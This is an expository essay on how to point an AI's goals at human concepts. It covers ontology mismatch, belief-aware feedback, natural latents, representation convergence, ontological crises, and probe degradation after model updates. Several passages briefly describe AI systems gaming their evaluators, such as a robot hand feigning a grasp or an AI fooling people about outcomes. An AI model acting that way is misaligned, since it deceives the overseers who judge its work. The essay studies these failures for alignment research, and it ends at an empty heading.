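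Solving one of these difficulties may leave the others unsolved. For example, a perfect simulation of the person's judgment would let the AI predict exactly how she would rank any set of pictures. But a planner that used the simulation as its objective would search for worlds that look good to her, including ones with well-hidden atrocities.

Demski uses depression as an example of ontology mismatch. People speak of depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people could think of it only as a single condition, while an AI modelled the separate problems and their interactions and had no variable for depression. The AI's model should make it better at helping, but it could not evaluate the goal "reduce depression". It should not aim instead to convince people that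 their depression has gone, or switch to the human model, which would make its treatments worse.

Wentworth looks for the best translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognize this rather than act on the least bad one. He suggests starting from the person's point of view. Let D be the true level of depression in her model, D_AI the AI's estimate and D_self her own estimate. The AI is useful to her if, according to her beliefs, D_AI is strongly correlated with D. Correlation with D_self is the wrong target because the AI could achieve it by fooling her.

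A person can consistently believe that an AI's estimate is better than her own. People already think this way about experts. A patient might trust a psychiatrist with an outstanding research record to judge how depressed she is, even if she could not follow the psychiatrist's theory. Demski proposes that an AI should pursue values using models that, by people's own judgment, track what they care about.

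This removes the need for a variable-by-variable dictionary, but it depends heavily on people having well-founded beliefs about the AI. They can examine its design and its record. However, an AI that gains from being trusted has a reason to appear accurate, and its record will contain few checks on matters that people cannot judge for themselves.

### Reading feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

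In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. A system that treated this feedback as approval of what the hand actually did would learn to hold its hand in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting the feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. Given the information that she thought she saw a grasp, the system can infer that she values grasping.

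They assume that she thinks in terms of a fixed set of features. Let ξ be the full course of events and o what she observes of it. The vector λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is actually present, and ε(o) lists how strongly she believes it to be present. R lists how much she values each feature. Then

- the true value of what happened is G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R
- her feedback is F(o) = ε(o) · R

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A human belief model consists of the features, λ, ε and any known restrictions on R. If a designer has all of these, each piece of feedback is a linear equation in the unknown values R.

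In one of their examples, a child called Alice scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 imply a value of 2 for a non-linear plot and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict what Alice will think of any story with known features. If the designer also knows that children's values for scariness and moral lessons are always equal and opposite, three scores are enough, without story 3.

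The feedback leaves an ambiguity if some change to R would alter the true value of a course of events without altering any of the evaluator's scores. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no such change exists. A model is complete if every λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the vectors ε(o) for the observations the evaluator has judged.

They show how completeness can fail with an evaluator who scores computer programs on vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of the four programs has a vulnerability that she doesn't notice. If the other three have none, her scores contain no information about how much she dislikes vulnerabilities, so even a utility function that rewards them fits her feedback. A learner with the correct belief model can at least detect that this information is missing. A learner that assumes she notices everything would see the vulnerable program score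 as well as a safe one and conclude that she is indifferent to vulnerabilities.

Adding a program with a vulnerability that she does notice removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the other vulnerability. The learner that assumes she notices everything still gets the penalty wrong. Its data contain two vulnerable programs, only one of which lost points, so its least-squares estimate is half the true penalty. Knowing what she overlooked therefore helps even when her feedback contains mistakes.

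In practice nobody has a list of the features a person thinks in. Lang and Forré therefore look for a model that covers hers, meaning that it can express every combination of values and feedback that hers can. One way to get this is a linear map Ψ that turns the covering model's features into the person's, and does so both for what happened and for what she believes happened:

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) and Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o).

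Here the hats mark the covering model. If that model is also complete, any set of values that reproduces her feedback gives the correct G, so the designer does not need to find Ψ. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as hers, so the designer may need feedback on more observations. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a large pretrained network, because sparse autoencoders already find linear maps from such networks' internal states to features that people can interpret.

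The proposal is theoretical, and it requires a good model of a person's mistakes, which may be as hard to get as a good model of her values. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a reason why some such model is unavoidable. It concludes that a training objective cannot depend directly on variables that are latent for the developers. Feedback depends on ε, and only the belief model connects that feedback to λ.

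A deeper limitation of λ is that Lang and Forré assume every feature in the person's ontology has a true strength in every course of events. This is reasonable for "the robot grasped the ball", but "the ancestors are pleased" may have no true strength. Their framework handles an evaluator's mistakes about what happened, while Wentworth's fifth step concerns mistakes about what kinds of things exist.

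### Natural latents

A covering model works because the person's features are a function of the model's features. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which such a relationship is guaranteed, even if we don't know how the other model works internally. This result is probably the strongest partial answer to the pointers problem so far.

Their theorem concerns two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may reach them in completely different ways. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. Alice's model has a variable for the die's bias, and she wants to know whether that variable must be recoverable from whatever Bob's network uses.

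Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what they observe, and Λ a latent variable. Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Everything that one part reveals about the other goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In terms of entropy, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X.

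A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, that they agree on how to divide the observations into these two parts, and that each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

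The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice can compute her variable from either part, so Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Bob's variable Λ_B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal Λ_A, Λ_A is independent of itself given Λ_B, which is possible only if it is constant for each value of Λ_B. Λ_A is therefore a function of Λ_B.

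For the converse, suppose that Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable. This is clumsy but allowed, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Alice's variable must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, the argument works in both directions, so each variable determines the other.

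Temperature is the standard example. Take two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled into equilibrium in a closed box. Measuring either region gives an accurate estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates nearly agree, which is approximate redundancy. Collisions between molecules quickly scramble everything else, so once the temperature is known, the details of one region give almost no further information about the other, which is approximate mediation. Anyone who predicts both regions with a mediating variable must have the temperature somewhere in that variable, whether or not they have a word for it. So if an agent's model of the heated room uses such a variable, it contains the temperature that the goal "keep the air at 21 °C" refers to.

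Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove that small violations lead to small errors. Their worked example uses a more general form of the result, in which any mediating variable almost determines any variable that is almost redundant. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median result (heads or tails, whichever was more common), then repeats the procedure.

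The coin's bias mediates exactly, since the two batches are independent once the bias is known. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same one. The average uncertainty that remains is 0.058 bits. This comes almost entirely from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of cases and leave roughly one bit of uncertainty each. The theorem then bounds how uncertain the median can be for someone who knows only the bias:

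0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits,

where the 0 is the error in mediation. Before learning the bias, the uncertainty is 1 bit.

Redundancy also depends on how the observations are divided. A single roll of a die reveals very little about its bias, so the bias is not redundant over individual rolls. It is approximately redundant over two batches of 500 rolls, because either batch gives a good estimate of it.

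Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser definition of a natural latent, in which each of three variables (the latent and two observables) mediates between the other two. Such triples are relatively easy to look for in data. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they tried to prove that whenever such a latent exists, one that the observables determine also exists, with a comparable error. One step of the proof was invalid and they could not repair it, but they published a new proof in a follow-up post in August 2026.

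### What the theorem leaves open

Natural latents do not always exist. Suppose the tenant reports every morning and every evening whether she is comfortable. She answers "yes" half the time, and her two answers agree on 80% of days. All four combinations of answers occur, so the only variable that can be determined with certainty from either answer alone is a constant. Knowing a constant doesn't make her answers independent, so this pair has no exact natural latent. Grouping her answers into two long batches might reveal a lasting preference, as it does with the die, but not how comfortable she was on a particular day.

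There can also be too many natural latents. Adragna points out that if "dog" is a natural latent over a collection of dogs, the members of every subset of that collection also share information. A collection of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets. The theorem implies that any natural latents over these subsets will translate, but it doesn't determine which ones an AI would learn to use or which one a person means by a word.

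The requirement of equal predictions is a bigger problem for AI, since people use a powerful model because it predicts better than they do. Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so the theorem can still apply to ordinary matters such as room temperature. In the SmartVault, though, a person who trusts the hacked camera expects a later inspection to find the diamond, while the predictor expects an empty case. So they disagree about the observations that would link "the diamond is safe" to anything in the predictor.

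Even where the theorem applies, the function of Bob's variable may be a complicated function of an enormous latent state, and the theorem doesn't give a method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents over which parts of the world.

A shared variable also doesn't specify a goal. If both the tenant and the AI represent the temperature, the AI can still use that variable to keep her cold. One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's *The Plan* (2025) distinguishes having a human concept from being able to point at it. The theorem concerns only having the concept, and directing a planner toward it is a separate step.

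Condensation, a related theory developed by Sam Eisenstat, narrows some of these gaps. Demski's introduction, *Condensation* (2025), describes it as similar to natural latents in goals and methods. Condensation breaks a model into many latent variables, each attached to the observations it helps explain, and scores how efficiently they explain them. If two models both get perfect scores, each variable in one is a function of the corresponding variable in the other together with the more general variables above it. The theory can therefore compare whole systems of concepts, such as clusters within clusters, but it still needs single observations to determine the relevant variables.

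### Evidence that models converge

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader claim that the world has high-level patterns which a wide range of minds will represent in roughly the same way, and that many human concepts refer to these patterns. The theorem lends it some support. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediating variable can have, so a system that must predict one part of the world from another through a channel of limited capacity may learn to represent it. It also contains all the redundantly available information, so it is useful to a system that must still work after losing any one input. Wentworth and Lorell present these as intuitive reasons to expect convergence, not as part of the proof.

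Wentworth and Lorell also cite empirical evidence. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and engineers can often merge parts of different networks successfully. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that shared concepts are largely the default, but that we have no guarantee of them.

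Much of the recent debate concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even across different kinds of data, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, including some convergence with the human brain, but finds no consensus about what the models are converging to.

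Whether models' representations become more alike as the models grow depends a good deal on how researchers measure similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores by comparing them with the scores that random rearrangements of the data would produce. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes their findings. After the correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size, but measures of whether two models give an item the same nearest neighbors continued to rise. Larger models were more likely to place the same two images close together, for instance, but not to place them the same distance apart.

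*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more skeptical. It compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters using CKA, one of the measures of overall similarity. Models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored only 0.612. The similarity among trained models was also strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper attributes the convergence it found to shared architecture and data, and denies that it is evidence of a common model of reality. The random baseline shows that a high CKA score is weak evidence of convergence, but it doesn't account for the agreement about neighbors, which remained after the correction by Gröger and colleagues.

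In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), philosophers also object to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. Models trained on photographs, text and code made by people may instead converge on the world as people record it. Even if that explains the similarity, a model that shares human concepts is still easier to translate, which helps when giving an AI a goal. The worry is more serious for a system that learns mainly from its own experiments, at scales or with instruments that people don't use.

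A planner also needs more than agreement about neighbors. In TwoRoom, latent distances that were informative only for nearby positions misdirected the planner when goals were distant. Similarly, a person and an AI may agree about which familiar situations are alike but differ about the unfamiliar ones that a planner's search produces.

### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

The case for natural abstractions is strongest for physical quantities. In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that energy, volume and the number of particles summarize everything an observer can use to predict the state of a gas a short time later. This follows from how the gas behaves, so it holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

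A commenter on *The Plan* objects that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" are different. These concepts may be natural for people because of how human minds work, and much less natural for an AI with another architecture. Jokes have little in common physically. They seem to form a category because people find them funny, so a mind that never finds anything funny has less reason to group them together.

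One reply is that people are part of the AI's environment. An AI that predicts conversations has to predict when people will laugh, and laughter, repeated jokes and ticket sales are all evidence of what is funny. A variable for humor could therefore be useful to an AI that has no sense of humor, much as a deaf person can learn which music is popular. This seems right for ordinary cases. But the commenter's objection also covers how people would extend their concepts if they became wiser or better informed, which depends on the kind of mind they have. Data about what people find funny or loving now may not determine those extensions.

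Honesty raises a related difficulty. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a person who deceives ants by setting out poison that they will carry home as food. Most people wouldn't call this dishonest, perhaps because people and ants don't communicate as partners. If honesty makes sense only between agents of roughly similar standing, it is unclear how a far more capable AI would apply the concept to people. Another commenter contrasts an ambush in war with a false white flag. Both are deceptive, but only the false flag is an abuse of a signal that both sides want to be able to trust. A third suggests that "honesty" already contains a judgment that the behavior is good. If so, an AI that learned a neutral concept of deception from such cases would not have learned what people mean by honesty.

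Even concepts of physical objects can depend on who uses them. Rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats look quite different, but they belong together because one person can sit on each of them. The concept is useful to anyone who deals with human bodies, but it doesn't follow from the structure of the objects alone.

Mind-dependent concepts can still be shared. As Rane and colleagues note, people's own concepts of love and democracy match only loosely, and people reduce misunderstandings by talking and working together. But a loose match between two people is usually good enough because neither is optimizing the world for her own version of the concept.

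### Where the theory stands

Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as a starting point rather than a finished theory of concepts. According to *The Plan*, the mathematics identifies what information a high-level description should contain but is much less help in determining how to represent it. For example, it may show that temperature and volume belong in a law about gases without giving the law itself. Wentworth and Lorell also lack a way to turn a high-level description back into a realistic low-level state, which a planner would need to imagine a described outcome in detail.

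They understand the workings of learned models even less. Ideally, a researcher could discover how networks represent patterns in general, then use this to identify the patterns a particular network has found. Wentworth and Lorell call this area wide open, and in 2025 they moved most of their effort from natural latents to looking for the next way to make progress.

Critics in the comments think the theory generalizes from too few examples. One argues that it lumps particular objects, such as one rigid body, together with categories, such as trees, although the two work differently. Another says that a formula for good concepts is as unlikely as a formula for a strong economy, because many separate ideas contribute to each.

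*A Test Suite for Concepts*, published in June 2026, responds to the shortage of examples. Its author is learning the theory and finds that existing work returns again and again to gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and rarely discusses friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. The post proposes a broader list on which to test the mathematics:

- balls in general, and a particular ball called Bluey
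- oranges
- a closed volume of gas
- dogs in general, and a particular dog called Fido
- monogamy
- consciousness

The list contains only nouns, and the post leaves constructing a latent variable for each item to later posts. The post also includes two worries about the more abstract items. Eliezer Yudkowsky suspects that an AI might share none of the concepts people use to reflect on themselves, and Charlie Steiner suspects that there will be too many candidate concepts for human values.

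Much work remains before this approach can handle a concept like monogamy. With a gas, it is obvious which regions to compare, and measuring either one gives the temperature. For monogamy, someone must first choose which observations to compare. They could choose a couple's public conduct and their private messages, but public conduct alone does not determine whether the couple is monogamous, because two people who appear devoted in public may each have other partners.

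## What happens to a goal when the model changes

A designer who has found the right variable in an agent's model can lose it when the agent learns something new. Suppose the agent's utility function scores the states of one model, and the agent then replaces that model with one that predicts better but has no such states. The utility function no longer applies to what the agent predicts. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

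In one of de Blanc's examples, which resembles the heated room, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its designer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. A goal about sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings keep the same format when the model changes. De Blanc rejects such a goal because the agent may manipulate the readings.

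### The same model in different coordinates

A goal can lose its meaning even if the agent learns nothing new about the world. Suppose a household robot's latent state has two coordinates, z₁ for the position of a cup and z₂ for the position of a knife, and the designer stores the goal "first coordinate above 2". The robot's model then goes through retraining, which happens to rotate the coordinates by 45°:

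z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Let Q be this rotation, and let E, F and D be the old encoder, dynamics model and decoder. The new ones are

E′(h) = Q E(h), F′(z′, a) = Q F(Q⁻¹z′, a), D′(z′) = D(Q⁻¹z′).

Each Q⁻¹ undoes the rotation before the old rule applies, so the new model predicts exactly the same observations. The stored goal, however, now selects different situations:

| Situation | Old state | Goal met? | New state | Goal met? |
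|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup at 3, knife at 3 | (3, 3) | Yes | (0, 4.2) | No |
| Cup at 1, knife at −2 | (1, −2) | No | (2.1, −0.7) | Yes |

The goal now depends on the gap between the cup and the knife, so the robot can meet it by moving the knife. A designer who knows Q can correct the goal to (z₁′ + z₂′)/√2 > 2. But the prediction error is the same before and after the model changes, so the designer can't tell from it that the goal needs correcting.

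Rotations like this are a known ambiguity of the popular training method behind LeWorldModel's Gaussian term. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that if a world consists of independent Gaussian variables that change in simple noisy steps, perfect training recovers those variables only up to a rotation or reflection. Two perfectly trained models of the same world can therefore have different coordinates.

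Klindt and colleagues also proved that the rotation makes no difference to planning if it leaves the cost unchanged, as it does when the cost is distance from the origin. It can change the cost for the goal "first coordinate above 2". Rotating the current state and the goal together preserves the distance between them, so a goal image still works if the new encoder encodes it again, but a latent goal saved from the old encoder does not.

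*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026), the source of the cup and knife example, removes most of the ambiguity. A Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle, so no statistic of the latent values can reveal a rotation. But a coordinate that mixes the cup with the knife affects every observed variable that either of them affects. DSReg therefore chooses the rotation with the fewest dependencies between coordinates and observed variables. Zheng and colleagues proved that this separates the true variables if no two of them affect exactly the same observed variables and their effects don't cancel out. The order and signs of the coordinates remain arbitrary, so someone still has to check whether, for example, the first coordinate is now the knife's position.

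### De Blanc's map between two models

A rotation pairs each old state with exactly one new state. De Blanc's method also covers models with different numbers of states. He represents each model as a finite list of hidden states, a matrix Tˣ for each action x that holds the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A that holds the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

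Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The designer wrote the utility function U for O₀. De Blanc looks for a function φ that translates each state s of O₁ into probabilities over the states r of O₀. The new utility is then an average of old ones:

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) · U(r).

To find φ, he adds a translation in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. For example, the agent can translate a state of O₁ into O₀, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back. This should match what O₁ predicts directly. The full set of conditions is

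- φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x
- A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows the more they differ. A computer search then adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ to make the total divergence as small as it can. The search uses only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states or the utility function.

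In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches gave this translation:

| New square | Corresponding old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
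| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. If the old squares had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. It assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and he leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. His search also stopped at several local optima, and a different φ can produce a different goal.

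Relying on structure alone also fails when two old states respond to every action in the same way and produce the same readings, but the agent values only one of them. The matrices then cannot determine which of the two a new state corresponds to. The method is therefore weakest for goals about things the agent can neither observe nor affect, such as the happiness of Wentworth's missing friend.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

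A designer might try to prevent the crisis by fixing the kinds of things the agent can believe exist. Arbital describes a diamond-making agent whose designer knows about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. The agent considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, and its utility function counts the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Every hypothesis has the same format, so the function can score any future the agent imagines.

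The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. It cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow that. Its simplest available explanation is that the universe is made of indivisible atoms and contains an enormous computer, also made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but it would have no reason to value the diamonds that its designer wanted.

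Allowing the agent to believe in quantum physics does not help if its utility function still recognises only indivisible carbon atoms. Suppose every quantum universe gets the same utility c, and the agent gives a total probability ε to universes of indivisible atoms. The expected utility of an action a is

(1 − ε) · c + ε · E[diamond | a, indivisible atoms].

The first term is the same for every action, so the agent's choice depends only on the second, even if ε is one in a billion. The agent would be almost certain that it lives in a quantum universe, but would still choose its actions for their effects in the other kind.

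Intuitively, the agent should redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls finding a rule for this the utility rebinding problem and says that there is no candidate formula. De Blanc's map is arguably a candidate for very small models. Writing today's physics into the agent would only postpone the problem, since people have known about quantum fields for less than a century.

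A change in how an agent represents things could disconnect its goal from what the goal refers to, and this is probably a more immediate worry than new physics. A practical agent would model an aeroplane's wings as shapes when studying airflow and as atoms when studying corrosion. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about matter.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, traces the problem to the assumption that utility must be a function of complete physical worlds. He proposes assigning values directly to events the agent can think about, such as "there is a diamond on the table". Tables and quarks have equal standing in this approach, because the agent infers both from experience. A discovery about quarks adds detail to the event without removing it. The values only have to be coherent, meaning that an event's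 value equals the probability-weighted average of the values of the more specific events it divides into.

A reviewer of the essay agrees that the problem is real but finds only a hint of a solution. The reviewer says a complete solution would specify the language that describes the events and how the agent revises the values assigned to those events as it learns. The reviewer also denies that agents have to give up utility functions over worlds, and points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps such functions but replaces ordinary expected values. The reviewer concedes that this theory has its own caveats.

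### Edge cases that new concepts create

Once the diamond-making agent learns about neutrons, it can distinguish carbon-12 from carbon-14, which has two more neutrons but forms the same chemical bonds. The old goal doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because the old model could not represent the difference between the two isotopes.

Demski's coherence condition doesn't settle it either. Suppose the agent values a diamond at 10 and learns that 1% of diamonds consist of carbon-14. The condition allows it to value both kinds at 10, or to value carbon-12 diamonds at about 10.1 and carbon-14 diamonds at 0, because both choices average to 10.

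Few people care which isotope is in a diamond, but they do care whether chimpanzees are persons, and Arbital draws a parallel between the two questions. People used to value whole human minds, then learned that minds depend on parts, such as a frontal cortex and the capacities for empathy, planning and language. Chimpanzees have some of these parts, in smaller sizes, but lack recursive language. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of such parts implicitly decides whether chimpanzees qualify, and so how much they matter. They would still have to make that decision even if they knew every fact about chimpanzee brains.

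Such cases may also become more common after the translation, because a planner whose goal is to increase the number of persons has a reason to look for the easiest thing to produce that still counts as a person.

Not every change of model requires a value judgment. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the term covers several problems of very different difficulty. The easiest have a bridge law, a rule that connects a concept in one theory to a concept in another. His examples can be arranged by what a translation would need:

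| How the old concept relates to the new model | Example | What a translation needs |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge law connects them | Heat and the motion of molecules | Facts about the world |
| Many new kinds correspond to it | Pain in people and in chimpanzees | Facts, and a decision about which kinds count |
| Nothing corresponds to it | Finding a sister who does not exist | A decision about whether any goal remains |

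The first row is probably enough for the heated room. An agent that starts to model individual molecules can calculate the air temperature from their average energy and keep aiming for 21 °C. The tenant's comfort more likely belongs in the second row, because a detailed model of her body may replace comfort with several separate conditions.

### Ways to carry a goal across

The agent could ask people what they meant, which should work well for carbon-14 because the question is easy to understand and the agent's designer can answer it. But Arbital warns that the agent's goal of consulting its programmers may also need translating. If the agent learned that programmers are made of carbon atoms and now finds only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask.

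Christiano's reply to the diamond puzzle is persuasive here too, since an agent that learned the word "programmer" from experience could relearn it under the new physics. A more lasting difficulty is that the agent must notice there is a question to ask, and people must understand it. The goal of the robot with rotated coordinates still returns a yes or no for every state, so nothing would prompt the robot to ask.

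A second approach defines the goal by a role or structure that should be recognisable in any model. The designer writes a program that searches the model for whatever fits the description, and the agent reruns it after each change. Natural latents are promising targets because they may survive a change of model. But a description can decide edge cases by accident. Arbital's search looks for units that are bound to four others in a tetrahedron and that each contain six things of each of three kinds. These are the electrons, protons and neutrons of carbon-12, so the description excludes carbon-14.

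It also excludes carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of natural carbon. If an atom counts only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond don't count. Dropping the numbers makes the description too broad, because silicon atoms also bind to four others of their kind in a tetrahedron.

The agent could instead keep several translations and weight each by its probability. Suppose it gives 70% probability to a translation that counts carbon-14 diamonds and 30% to one that doesn't. One plan makes 100 carbon-14 diamonds, and another makes 60 carbon-12 diamonds. The first plan has the higher average score, 70 versus 60, but a 30% chance of being worthless. A more cautious rule that compares worst cases would choose the second plan.

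Arbital's preferred approach is for the agent to ask about such ambiguities, especially when they lead to different plans. An agent that keeps several translations can tell when to ask by checking whether they disagree. Keeping them doesn't determine the 70% and 30%, though. If the choice is a value judgment, observing more carbon will not change those numbers, and the agent would need evidence about what people want.

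### What happens when present systems are retrained

Something close to the rotated coordinates occurs in existing agents. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, 2025) split agents trained on a driving game into an encoder and a controller that chooses actions from the latent state. They joined the encoder from one training run to the controller from another. Although both runs had learned the same task on the same green background, the combined agent scored only 175 on average.

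The researchers collected pairs of latent states that the two encoders produced for the same scenes, and fitted a linear transformation and a shift to map between them. With this map, the score rose to 822, comparable to that of agents trained as a whole. The same method worked much less well in a game about landing a spacecraft, perhaps because a small error in the latent state there can cause a crash.

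In language models, the nearest thing to a stored goal is a probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models for properties such as harmful requests and private information, then changed the models without retraining the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all updates, drops of this size were most common for private-information probes, at 57% of cases, and least common for probes that detect requests a model should refuse, at 8%.

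New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still present but encoded differently. Duan also fitted maps from the new activations to the old ones, using the same prompts in both models and no labels. These maps repaired the old probes in all 111 cases that needed it, although a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost accuracy or reached an AUROC above 0.70.

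Longer training can do more damage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases tested, but a rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. So real training also stretches and mixes the coordinates in ways the cup-and-knife example leaves out.

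*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports more reassuring results. Tsatsos trained probes to separate safe from unsafe requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models derived from those bases. The direction that separated the two kinds of request had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test. Duan's most stable probes used the same prompts, but on those prompts *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of roughly 8 to 10 points out of 100 after a 3-billion-parameter model learned to refuse more requests. The size of the loss seems to depend on the model and the training, so a designer would have to test each update.

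After the model changes, a probe may still work as a monitor but be a poor goal. Suppose the direction that represents the goal has turned by 30°, and a planner can move the latent state 10 units in any direction. If the planner follows the old direction, it moves the state 8.7 units in the direction the designer wanted and 5 units in an unrelated one. If the state is easier to move in the unrelated direction, the planner will mostly move it that way.

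All these repairs require the old model or its recorded activations, and they work only if the new model still represents the same property. Dingeto also produced a case where the property was lost, by training small language models so that their activations moved closer to versions reconstructed from text descriptions of them. The models predicted text as well as before, but even newly trained probes could no longer read some facts that the activations had previously contained. Mapping the new states to the old ones cannot restore a goal about such a fact.

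Dingeto's remedy is to add outputs during training that must predict chosen content from the model's internal state. On a model with 160 million parameters, this raised the AUROC of new probes for that content from about 0.8 to between 0.97 and 0.99 in the better configurations. The method protects only content that the designer chose before training and could supply correct answers for.

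## Inferring the objective from the model's picture of a person

A designer who doesn't know which variables to label or protect could instead start from the model's representation of a person. A model that predicts the heated room well must also predict the tenant, so it contains, in some form, information about what she would do in many situations. If her choices are evidence of what she wants, an AI could infer her utility function from the model and pursue it.

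*Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen et al., 2022) turned this idea into a design for an agent. The design takes its core from Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, but leaves out much of her mathematics. It applies inverse reinforcement learning to the model's prediction of a person's whole policy, not just to recorded actions. The evidence therefore includes what the person would do in situations that have never arisen, and whatever the model has learned about people in general.

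### From predictions to plans

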